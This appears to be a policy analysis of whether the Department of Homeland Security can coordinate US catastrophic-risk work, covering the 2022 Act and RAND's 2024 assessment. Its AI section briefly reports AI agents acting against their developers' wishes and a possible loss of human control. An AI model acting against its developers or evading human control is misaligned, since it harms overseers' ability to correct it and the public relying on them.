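# The Department of Homeland Security as a home for US catastrophic-risk coordination

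## What a home for catastrophic-risk work must do, and what DHS is

No standing body in the United States government coordinates work on risks large enough to damage civilization. The existing work is spread across many agencies. NASA tracks asteroids, the US Geological Survey studies volcanoes, the Department of Health and Human Services prepares for pandemics, and the Department of Energy maintains the nuclear stockpile. Could the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) coordinate all this?

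Congress has already gone some way toward that answer. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, responsible for assessing such risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* discusses an earlier Senate bill that would have set up an interagency task force to study how the government should prepare. Lawmakers have therefore considered at least two designs: a committee drawn from many departments, and a single department that must consult the others. But assessing a risk is a much smaller job than coordinating the whole government's response, and DHS could be suited to assessment but not to coordination.

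### How US law sizes a catastrophe

Congress has defined three relevant terms in the U.S. Code. A catastrophic incident is a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to people, infrastructure, the economy or government "in an area." Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale." Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction."

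A risk is a possibility that officials have to judge beforehand, sometimes when nothing like it has ever happened, whereas an incident has a date, a place and victims.

Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and overwhelmed the levees around New Orleans, is a clear case of a catastrophic incident. It wrecked one region, but the rest of the country still had power, hospitals, trucks and airports, and could send help.

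If the power failed across the whole country for months, water pumps, phone networks, fuel stations and hospitals would lose their electricity and then run through their backup supplies. Such failures can start small. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to beg residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the entire gas distribution system from collapsing. Automakers had to halt production. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) uses the case to show how an accident at one company can affect the wider public. Michigan could still draw on its neighbors, but a national blackout would leave no intact region to draw on. The legal definition of a catastrophic incident is broad enough to cover such a blackout, since an incident of this kind may have "a sustained national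 impact over a prolonged period of time." In the U.S. Code, Congress also told DHS to plan for the complete and prolonged failure of several levels of infrastructure. Power stations in Europe and Asia would keep running, however, so the blackout would be a catastrophe for the United States and a severe economic shock for the world, but it would not clearly set human civilization back.

An engineered pandemic could leave no unaffected country to send help. Someone builds or alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or kills more often, and it crosses borders before most governments know it exists. Every country then needs the same masks, drugs and nurses in the same weeks. If the disease were deadly enough, it would meet the definition of a global catastrophe. It would have to be far worse to threaten extinction, but no sharp line divides the two. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024),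 who wrote the first assessment under the 2022 Act at the research organization RAND, treat extinction as the extreme end of the same range of outcomes.

The statute is less clear-cut than these three examples suggest, because Congress also defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" to include anything that might cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, even if the harm is not global. Whatever caused the blackout could therefore count as a global catastrophic *threat* even if the damage stayed inside the United States. The examples in the statute are nuclear war, the worst pandemics, giant volcanic eruptions, collisions with asteroids or comets, climate change that is "sudden and severe," and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. Gradual warming is not listed, but that does not rule it out, since these are only examples.

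### The department

DHS came out of a dispute over how to coordinate federal agencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush put Tom Ridge in charge of a homeland security office in the White House. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, critics in Congress complained that agencies were resisting Ridge's oversight and that he had no authority over their budgets. Some lawmakers wanted to write the office into law and give it some budget powers, while leaving the agencies where they were. Others wanted to merge the agencies into one organization with a clear chain of command. Each proposal had the support of a blue-ribbon commission, and Congress chose the merger.

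The Homeland Security Act became law on November 25, 2002, and EBSCO's *Creation of the Department of Homeland Security* describes the result as the largest federal reorganization since the creation of the Department of Defense in 1947. The Department of Homeland Security gives the number of agencies it absorbed as 22. They came from 12 departments and brought some 200,000 employees, by the count in Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security*, and some of those employees resented the loss of their old independence. (The Congressional Research Service arrives at nearly three dozen, because it counts "other entities" as well as agencies.)

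The merger was large, but it left many federal bodies outside the new department. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Bush administration's fiscal year 2004 funding request for infrastructure protection covered 28 federal entities that were not part of DHS. The government still had to coordinate this work, now between the department and the agencies outside it.

DHS has nine operational components. Seven, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Transportation Security Administration, deal with borders, immigration, travel security, law enforcement or the coast. The other two do most of the work that bears on catastrophic risk. FEMA coordinates federal disaster preparation, response and recovery. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 out of an older DHS directorate, helps owners protect infrastructure such as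 power lines, water systems and computer networks. A headquarters under the Secretary sits above the components. It includes the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans (the DHS policy office), which works on questions that cut across the department and runs no operations of its own.

This arrangement may not last. In July, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog* (Recamara, 2026) reported on a bill that would take FEMA out of DHS. Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, wants to go further and turn DHS's major components into standalone agencies, according to *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in June. CISA was still rebuilding after staffing cuts in October, when *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described its new strategy.

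### Planning for all hazards

One of the two ideas behind nearly everything FEMA and CISA do is the all-hazards approach. Planners start from consequences that many disasters share, such as people without shelter, crowded hospitals and blocked roads, and build the capacity to deal with each. The same cots, generators and radio channels can then be used after an earthquake, a flood or a bombing, so planners don't have to predict which one is coming.

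The founders of DHS had terrorism in mind, and so did the public. In a Gallup poll right after the 2001 attacks, 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. By the second half of 2005 the figure had fallen to between 6 and 8 percent, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how much damage a storm and a failed levee could do. In 2006 a task force of the department's advisory council called the strategy of guarding assets against attack "brittle" because the government could not protect every target. In 2013 President Barack Obama made resilience against all hazards the stated aim of infrastructure policy.

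The approach is attractive for catastrophic risk because the worst events may be ones that no planner has imagined, but sometimes the right response depends heavily on the cause of the disaster. A crowded shelter, for example, saves lives after a hurricane but spreads infection during a pandemic. Campbell and Louis-Charles, writing for the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, grant that the model is efficient for sudden disasters but find it too rigid for slow ones such as drought, extreme heat and rising seas. They object partly to the Stafford Act, the 1988 law under which a president declares a disaster or emergency and releases federal aid. The law requires a distinct incident period, which a drought may never have. The two writers want FEMA to leave DHS, so they are not neutral about the department, but their point about the incident period does not depend on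 whether FEMA is part of DHS.

The all-hazards approach is also losing its official status. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a review that would move infrastructure policy from all-hazards to a "risk-informed" approach, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The White House released its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026 and again used the phrase "risk-informed" in announcing it (White House 2026). It is hard to tell how much this changes. The Congressional Research Service found no detailed explanation in the 2025 order of how the two approaches differ, and pointed out that all-hazards planners often weigh likelihood, vulnerability and consequence already.

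### Critical infrastructure and who looks after it

The other idea is critical infrastructure, which the U.S. Code defines as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Private companies own much of it.

DHS has had difficulty deciding what counts as critical infrastructure. It first tried to list individual assets. Its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. The entries were also inconsistent, with San Francisco listing its whole light rail system as one asset and New York City listing its subway stations separately. In 2007 Congress ordered a separate, classified list of the assets whose loss would do the most damage,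 and by May 2021 that list had 1,404 entries. But even a short list of assets does little to show how the failure of one can cause another to fail. CISA has since focused more on services that must keep running, which it calls National Critical Functions.

Federal officials divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, among them energy, water, health care and communications. Each has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency responsible for working with the companies and local governments in that sector. DHS, mostly through CISA, does this job alone for eight sectors and shares it for two more, transportation and government facilities. Other departments and agencies have the remaining six:

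| Sector | Sector risk management agency |
|---|---|
| Energy | Department of Energy |
| Health care and public health | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Water and wastewater | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Food and agriculture | Department of Agriculture |
| Financial services | Department of the Treasury |
| Defense industrial base | Department of Defense |

CISA, which is part of DHS, is the national coordinator for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. This gives DHS a broad view across them, but other agencies sometimes have more authority. During a declared grid security emergency, for example, the Secretary of Energy may issue orders to power grid operators. DHS leads the civilian nuclear sector as its sector risk management agency, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency, enforces the plants' safety rules. Most of the work between DHS and industry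 is voluntary.

### Five tests

A home for catastrophic-risk work seems to need five abilities, and an organization can easily have some of them without the others.

A home for catastrophic-risk work must be able to assess the risks. This is harder for engineered pandemics than for hurricanes, because there is no comparable record of past events to count. A useful assessment has to estimate separately how likely each threat is and how bad it would be, include the uncertainty in both estimates, and let a budget official compare threats as different as an asteroid and a virus.

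A home for catastrophic-risk work must be able to plan for a catastrophe's consequences. The 2022 Act lists food, water, shelter, basic communication, sanitation and health services, and public safety as basic needs. Planners should identify who will supply these when phones don't work and neighboring states have nothing to spare.

A home for this work must also be able to act on the causes of a catastrophe. This matters less for hurricanes, because no agency can stop the storm, and strong levees and a good plan are most of what a government can offer. It matters a great deal for an engineered pandemic, because the easiest time to intervene is before anyone releases the pathogen. For extinction it is all that matters, since nobody would be left to receive relief. The causes include laboratory accidents, which can also start a pandemic, as well as terrorism. In national preparedness policy,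 as Campbell and Louis-Charles describe it, "prevention" covers only terrorism.

The body must also be able to direct other departments. Giving them tasks, settling their disputes and moving their money is much harder than inviting them to a meeting. Ridge had this difficulty, and so did an earlier coordinator. President Bill Clinton created a national coordinator for infrastructure protection and counterterrorism in 1998. Two years later, a commission chartered by Congress found that the coordinator had too many other duties and no authority over programs or budgets.

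Last, the body's staff, money and legal mandate would have to survive changes of administration and the emergencies that take up the department's attention. Congress asked for estimates of risk over the next 30 years and a new report every ten years, while a president serves for eight years at most. Work of this kind is also easy to cut because it rarely has a visible success to show at budget time.

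## The 2022 law that gives DHS the task

The 2022 Act makes DHS responsible for assessing global catastrophic risk and planning how to keep American civilians fed, sheltered and safe through a catastrophe, but it does not make anyone responsible for preventing one. The Act takes up about six pages of the defense authorization act that became law on December 23, 2022. It now appears in the U.S. Code beside the statute that reformed FEMA after Hurricane Katrina.

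### The assessment

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator must coordinate the assessment with senior designees from 16 offices, departments and agencies. The U.S. Code lists the president's national security adviser, the White House science office, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nine departments (State, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Commerce, the Interior, the Treasury, Defense and Transportation), NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation and the US Agency for International Development. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Agriculture, even though food comes first in the Act's list of basic needs. The Secretary and the Administrator may add these two, or anyone else they think appropriate, but they don't have to.

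The first report was due by December 23, 2023. Another is due every ten years after that, so the next is due at the end of 2033. The reports go to the Senate's homeland security and armed services committees and to the House's transportation and armed services committees, but the House Committee on Homeland Security is not a named recipient.

Each report must give expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also list all potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and analyze the most concerning ones individually. The findings must be explained in lay terms, and the report must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next 10 years. Congress asked for estimates of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible," but attached no such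 condition to the cumulative estimate. This is odd because the cumulative estimate is harder to produce, since it has to combine all the separate threats and allow for the ways in which one can set off another.

The remaining items concern the government's ability to assess risk, and the list does not include a plan to reduce the risks. The Secretary must explain what limits the assessment, say what research, resources or legal authority would help, and recommend legislation to support future assessments.

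### The annex and the exercise

The planning requirement is narrower than the assessment, covering civilians in the United States and catastrophic incidents that happen there. The Act therefore addresses global risk almost entirely through the assessment.

The Secretary, working with the Administrator and the same federal partners, must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal agencies combine their resources to prevent, protect against, mitigate, respond to and recover from disasters, according to FEMA's *Federal Interagency Operational Plans*. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident. The strategy must cover work with states, tribes, companies and charities, ways to help households manage without government relief, and agreements with allied countries to supply aid.

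The planning assumptions are the most demanding part of the Act. Under the U.S. Code, planners must account for the possibility that:

- several levels of critical infrastructure are offline or destroyed, possibly including transportation, communications, energy, health care and water;
- state, local, tribal and territorial governments are equally affected or largely inoperable;
- the emergency has exceeded what those governments can handle under the Stafford Act and other disaster laws;
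- the military is fighting a war or a cyber conflict, or for some other reason can't add much help.

In most disasters, each of these would help. A strategy that relied on the Army to truck in water, or on an undamaged county government to hand it out, would not satisfy the Act. These conditions are closer to the months-long national blackout than to Hurricane Katrina.

Once the annex exists, the FEMA Administrator has a year to lead an exercise that tests the strategy. The Secretary then has another year to send Congress an after-action report. The Secretary must also recommend ways to better prepare the country and identify additional powers federal agencies might need. But Congress set no deadline for the annex, so the exercise and the report are never due if DHS doesn't write it.

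### How the bill lost its interagency committee

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a rather different bill on June 23, 2022. In the announcement, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, Portman said the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed deadly risks for which the country was not ready. Their bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022), would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience and a senior representative of the president would have co-chaired it. The president, with the committee's support, would have had to give Congress the assessment.

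Supporters thought the committee would coordinate agencies' scattered efforts. Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, both former members of Congress, argued that agencies worked on these threats separately, with different priorities and resources, and that nobody had ever made a whole-of-government assessment. The Federation of American Scientists expected the interagency committee to keep the resulting plans up to date and test them regularly.

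The June bill also set deadlines. The strategy for civilians was due within a year, an implementation plan 90 days later, a national exercise within a year of the plan, and a report on the exercise within a year after that. If Congress had enacted this text in December 2022, the last deadline would have fallen around March 2026.

The first big change came in committee on August 3, when members approved by voice vote a substitute offered by Portman and Alex Padilla of California, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The substitute kept and enlarged the interagency committee and required an assessment every ten years instead of only one. It also replaced the strategy due in a year with annexes that had no due date, and dropped the implementation plan. The timetable therefore already had this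 gap while the bill still put the president in charge.

The second change came with the defense act. The U.S. Senate printed the Senate committee's version on December 13, and ten days later a version without the interagency committee became law. The law gave the president's duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and required the Secretary and the Administrator to coordinate with the officials who would have sat on the interagency committee. It removed the intelligence director and the chair of the Federal Reserve from that list and added the Secretary of Transportation. The Senate committee's written report describes the older text, so it doesn't explain these changes.

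The final Act also omits several other requirements from the Senate version. One was a review of whether intelligence and early-warning systems could detect these threats. Others were an unclassified assessment and a public strategy, each with an optional classified annex. The Senate version also called for a report on whether the government's continuity plans, which cover how essential functions carry on after a disaster, would work in a global catastrophe. Carson and Rogers had called continuity planning the country's "last line of defense" and had treated the review of those plans as one of the bill's two critical steps.

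Congress also rewrote the definition of the threats. In both Senate versions, a threat had to be capable of significantly harming or destroying civilization on a global scale, or of causing extinction. The final wording added the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, which brought the definition closer to DHS's existing work.

### What Congress left out

The 2022 Act creates no office, assigns no staff and authorizes no money. Unless Congress adds funding, DHS has to pay for the assessment, the annex and the exercise out of budgets meant for other purposes. The Congressional Budget Office reviewed the committee version and found no effect on direct spending, which doesn't require a yearly vote. It did not estimate the discretionary costs, which Congress would have to fund through appropriations.

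The Secretary gets no power over the listed departments either. A clause near the end of the Act, absent from both Senate versions, rules out any new authority for the Secretary "except to coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. The exception does not mention the annex or the exercise. On a plain reading, the Secretary must use only the powers the office had before 2022 to write a strategy that depends on a dozen other agencies. Another clause, which the Senate committee added in August, protects the FEMA Administrator's existing authority over civilian emergency management.

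The Act requires the Secretary and the Administrator to coordinate with the designees, but it does not require the designees to answer questions, supply data or change their plans.

### What DHS has done since

By December 2026 only one of the Act's duties had produced a public result.

| Duty | Deadline | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | December 23, 2023 | RAND's report, October 2024 |
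| Annex to each operational plan | None | None |
| Exercise of the strategy | One year after the annex | None |
| Recommendations to Congress on readiness and powers | None | None |
| After-action report | One year after the exercise | None |

FEMA and the DHS Science and Technology Directorate assigned the assessment to a research center that RAND runs for the department. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on October 31, 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) credits DHS with publishing the report, which carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy.

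This report may not fulfill even the first duty. Willis and colleagues wrote that DHS had asked for help with the Act's "initial requirements" and that their analysis would inform FEMA's response to the Act, which suggests that they expected FEMA to produce something further. No such response is public, nor is any formal submission to the four committees. The statutory tasks they list as having taken on do not include the cumulative 30-year estimate. They also do not include the comprehensive list of threats, since the report covers only six.

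There is little evidence of how much the listed partners contributed. The report's acknowledgments name several people at DHS and FEMA and one at the Department of Health and Human Services, but nobody from the other 15 entries on the list. This is weak evidence that those 15 contributed little, because the report also thanks many unnamed people, and DHS could have consulted the partners separately.

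An annex could exist that outsiders have never seen. FEMA says it keeps certain operational plans off public systems because they contain sensitive information, and the final Act dropped the requirement to publish the strategy. But even an unpublished annex would have set a deadline for an exercise, and none of FEMA's recent large exercises looks like the one the Act describes.

FEMA holds a National Level Exercise every two years, and the results are not public. The 2024 scenario was a large hurricane in Hawaii, with cyberattacks in Guam adding to the supply problems. The 2026 exercise began in April and runs into 2027, and its participants include Colorado, several federal agencies and a trade association for electric utilities. Its scenario is infrastructure damage from cyberattacks that a transnational terrorist organization helped carry out, which is closer to the Act's planning assumptions.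 However, the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), which traces the legal basis of these exercises back to 1988, does not mention the 2022 Act. Priorities set by senior officials on the National Security Council often guide the choice of subject.

FEMA has also rehearsed its response to one of the threats named in the Act. In 2024 it joined NASA in a tabletop exercise about an asteroid that might hit Earth in 14 years. NASA and FEMA's *TTX5 quicklook report* lists as one of the gaps that disaster management plans for an asteroid impact "are not defined." The exercise was useful, but there is no sign that FEMA held it to meet the Act's requirement to test a strategy for feeding and sheltering civilians when most other help has failed.

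### Whether the Act makes DHS the default home

The argument for DHS as coordinator begins with the text of the 2022 law. Congress wrote global catastrophic risk and existential risk into law and made two DHS officials responsible for assessing them. The duty has no expiry date, so it binds future secretaries whether or not they care about the subject. The law's list of partners gives DHS a reason to contact nearly every relevant department. A president who wanted a coordinator could build on this law instead of starting again.

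The president or the Secretary may assign FEMA to coordinate the federal response to incidents that fall outside the Stafford Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. If FEMA is likely to end up managing unfamiliar kinds of catastrophe, that is another reason for its parent department to study them beforehand.

The reply is that coordination requires more frequent decisions than a report every ten years. Coordinating pandemic work, for example, means settling who watches for outbreaks, who buys the masks, and which department pays when each thinks the other should. Those questions come up every month. Apart from the annex and its exercise, which have no fixed dates, the Act does not require DHS and its partners to meet between assessments. FEMA's regular reporting does not fill that gap. The National Preparedness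 Report (FEMA, 2024) covers domestic preparedness and, for international threats, refers readers to the Director of National Intelligence, one of the two offices that Congress removed from the list of partners.

The reply is more convincing on coordination. The Act requires DHS to write an assessment and a plan, though the plan may not exist, and neither job involves running other departments' work. The interagency committee would not necessarily have done better. The Senate bill gave the committee no money and no control over its members' budgets, and by August it had no deadline for the strategy. A president with little interest could have let the committee do little more than meet occasionally. But the committee did have a co-chair who spoke for the president, and the Act gives DHS no equivalent.

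Congress gave the department a way to ask for more resources and authority. The assessment is supposed to identify which of these are missing, and the separate recommendations are supposed to name the powers agencies would need to carry out the strategy. A Secretary who wanted DHS to coordinate this work could use either one to request an office, a budget or a say over other departments' plans. Four years after the Act passed, no such request is public.

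## The 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment (the 2024 assessment) is the best evidence on whether DHS can assess global catastrophic risks, even though RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center wrote it. The center is one of the federally funded research and development centers, which work for the government under contract but keep their analysis independent.

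### How RAND did the work

Willis and colleagues searched research databases by keyword, then summarized what others had published. Officials and scholars advised them, and two peer reviewers commented on the assessment. The team did not run a structured expert elicitation, in which analysts put the same questions to many specialists and turn the answers into estimates. The team had 19 members. One covered asteroids and comets, three covered supervolcanoes, and each of the other four hazards had two.

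The 2024 assessment is based only on unclassified, nonsensitive literature. This restriction has little effect on its analysis of asteroids, since astronomers publish what they find. It has more effect on the analysis of nuclear war and biological weapons, because much of what governments know about their enemies' plans is secret. A classified companion study could have drawn on that intelligence.

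The six hazards follow the examples in the Act, except that the team narrowed "emerging technologies" to artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms by changing their genes. This left gaps, including severe solar storms, which could damage power grids. Willis and colleagues use such a storm to illustrate how governments can reduce a risk, for example with hardened electronics and spare transformers, but they don't assess how likely one is. The omission is odd in a study for DHS, which Congress had told to plan for long failures of infrastructure.

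For each hazard, the 2024 assessment covers the hazard's causes and potential harm, the quality of the evidence, how the risk might change over the next decade, and what could reduce it. It covers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of "human capability," which includes health and control over one's surroundings. It also includes harm that builds up slowly, which many definitions of catastrophe leave out.

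### Why there are so few probabilities

Willis and colleagues estimate likelihood and consequences for some hazards, but they argue against comparing all six mainly by probability. Evidence is too limited for many of the hazards, and they doubt that expert estimates would help much with new or poorly understood risks. The hazards also arise in such different ways that a focus on probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal." They prefer to describe the chain of events leading from each hazard to disaster, and to show which links scientists understand and where someone could intervene.

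An example in the assessment's climate chapter supports leaving out odds. When other researchers asked experts how likely the Amazon rainforest was to collapse by 2100 under moderate warming, the answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Nobody can rank risks with a range that wide. Still, a budget official has to divide money among the hazards, and without published odds will probably rely on private guesses that nobody can check. Publishing even a wide range would show how much the experts disagree.

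The main findings of the 2024 assessment were:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Worst consequences | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths | No change |
| Asteroids and comets | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km wide | Human extinction | Falling for asteroids, steady for comets |
| Pandemics | Natural ones could become two to four times as frequent by 2100; no agreed figure for engineered ones | Mass death and social disruption | Rising |
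| Climate change | Over 90 percent for warming above 2°C this century, under 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Hundreds of millions killed directly, possibly billions indirectly | Rising |
| AI | No estimate | Failing institutions and infrastructure, loss of human control | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

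### Volcanoes and asteroids

Estimates of likelihood are firmest for volcanoes and asteroids because both leave physical records, but even these estimates have changed greatly. A supereruption ejects about 1,000 cubic kilometers of material, and the smallest would be 100 times the size of Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption. None has happened in recorded history, so geologists estimate their frequency by dating old deposits and correcting for those that have eroded or not been found. One estimate put the average gap between supereruptions at 45,000 to 714,000 years. A later one, which corrected differently for missing deposits, put it at 17,000. Another team, studying layers of volcanic sulfur in ice from both Greenland and Antarctica, found signs of two huge eruptions that geologists had never identified in rock and estimated the gap at 14,300 years. Willis and colleagues settled on roughly 15,000.

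Hot gas and rock from a supereruption would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometers of the volcano. If the volcano were in the central United States, ash could wipe out perhaps 95 percent of the country's corn and soybean farming. The worst harm would come from sulfur high in the atmosphere, which would reflect sunlight, cool the planet for one to three years and ruin harvests. Willis and colleagues admit that the death toll in the table is weakly supported. They call most of the available numbers speculative, giving the example of a news website quoting a scientist. Nobody knows how to stop a supereruption, but warnings can save lives. Before Pinatubo erupted, 85,000 people left the area, which saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 of them.

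Governments have lowered the risk from asteroids more clearly than the risk from any other hazard. An object about 30 meters wide, enough to destroy a city, hits about once a century. One about 300 meters wide, enough to devastate a country, hits about once in 100,000 years. One about 10 kilometers wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, would wipe out humanity if nobody had prepared for it. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids over a kilometer wide that could hit Earth, and none of those poses a risk for at least a century. Many smaller ones are still undiscovered. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether a collision could change its path. A comet might give only a few months' warning, but comet impacts are less than 1 percent as likely as asteroid impacts.

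### Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war

The past is a weaker guide to hazards that people are changing. Natural pandemics are becoming more likely as people travel more and come into closer contact with wild animals. Willis and colleagues think a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 could come every 25 to 50 years, instead of about once a century. They extrapolated this estimate from the rise in outbreaks over the past hundred years rather than modeling it.

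Willis and colleagues cite other people's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Willis and colleagues, however, think a deliberate pandemic is unlikely to become a bigger risk than a natural one in the next decade, although this could change within 30 years. An attacker would have to obtain a pathogen, process it, turn it into a weapon, plan the attack and release it, and could fail at any step. The pathogen might also change in ways that don't suit the attacker. When researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through droplets, it stopped killing them.

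Ord and Willis's team disagree less than these figures suggest. Ord counts only disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, while Willis and colleagues mostly have in mind pandemics the size of COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 million to 100 million people. The difference matters for DHS because hospitals and stockpiles help much more against another COVID-19 than against a pathogen designed to be far worse. In the pandemic chapter, Willis and colleagues also wrongly claim that nobody has shown that MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, can pass between people. It spread from patient to patient in South Korean hospitals in 2015.

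The assessment's chapter on climate change predicts catastrophes in particular places and regions but describes a global one as unlikely by 2050. Most economic studies it cites predict that warming will cut output in 2100 by 1 or 2 percent, but some recent ones predict 10 to 20 percent, and a few predict more than half. The largest uncertainty is whether failures would set each other off, for example if several of the world's main grain regions lost their harvests in the same year. The chapter gives inconsistent dates for warming of 2 to 3°C, by 2100 in one passage and by midcentury in another.

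Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war differ so much because it depends on the decisions of a few leaders. Willis and colleagues think the risk is growing because international relations are worsening and arsenals, notably China's, are expanding. The indirect deaths would come mainly from nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and crops fail even in countries far from the war.

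The 2024 assessment argues that nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. If each city with at least 10 million people were hit by 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, the fires would put less than 165 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere in the worst case. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2.5 billion metric tons. The assessment concludes that nuclear war would cause extinction only if someone designed and used the weapons for that purpose. But the summary table at the front lists human extinction as a possible result without that condition, so an official who read only the summary would be misled.

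### Artificial intelligence

Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain." They thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure on its own. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling on any of this. On biological weapons, they relied on a 2023 RAND study in which language models recommended pathogens but made mistakes about how to obtain and develop them. They also stressed that making a weapon takes physical skills that a computer can't supply.

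Some of these 2024 judgments no longer hold. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the AI company Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The point about physical skills has held up better. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Evidence of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes has also grown. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

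The suggested remedies for AI risk include safer design, human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Willis and colleagues wrote that nothing was applicable under response and recovery, FEMA's specialty, because the form of the disaster was too uncertain. If they are right, the part of DHS with the most experience of catastrophe could contribute little on AI beyond its general planning, a problem that newer evidence does not resolve.

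### The missing 30-year estimate

Congress asked for a combined 30-year estimate of global catastrophic risk, but Willis and colleagues give only a direction in their summary, writing that the risk has been increasing in recent years and will probably increase further in the coming decade.

The assessment's estimates would be hard to combine into a total risk. At the rates it gives, the chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and about 3 in a million for an asteroid 3 kilometers wide, while the chance of nuclear war could be anywhere from almost nothing to more likely than not. A total would mostly depend on which nuclear estimate the analyst picked, and it would still need a figure for AI. Adding the risks would also miss interactions between hazards, such as thawing permafrost that exposes people to unfamiliar pathogens.

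These are good reasons to publish a wide range with an explanation, but they don't justify omitting an estimate the law requires. DHS could have asked RAND for a range or commissioned a separate expert elicitation.

### The recommendations

Willis and colleagues make five recommendations, all addressed to "the United States and other countries":

- use comprehensive risk assessments in managing these risks;
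- set up a coordinated and larger program of federally funded research;
- write plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate;
- expand international cooperation;
- adapt planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

None of the five gives a job to DHS or FEMA. The list includes a coordinated research program but doesn't name a coordinator. For supervolcanoes, the assessment does suggest that further work could be coordinated by a volcano disaster program and the agencies that fund it, the US Geological Survey and the US Agency for International Development.

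Under the advice to plan where the evidence is adequate, plans for AI and engineered pandemics would have to wait because the evidence for them was thinnest, even though Willis and colleagues expected both risks to grow. The all-hazards planning in the last recommendation would partly solve this problem, since it can go ahead without good evidence about each cause.

### Whether climate change counts as a global catastrophe

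About two weeks after the assessment came out, Pielke, a political scientist writing for the American Enterprise Institute, called it well done and stressed that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. That is accurate, since Willis and colleagues put the chance that projected warming threatens civilization or human survival at low but not zero. But they did not single out climate change in this way. They also thought nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction, and found little precedent for a pandemic that could.

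It is harder to say whether climate change counts as a global catastrophe in the assessment, which uses more than one threshold. Its general framework defines a global catastrophe, by one measure, as more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Its climate chapter uses a much higher threshold from another study, a quarter of the world's population, or about 2 billion people. The assessment cites a projection of 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050. At that rate, the toll would pass 10 million in about 19 years but would take more than 3,000 years to reach 2 billion.

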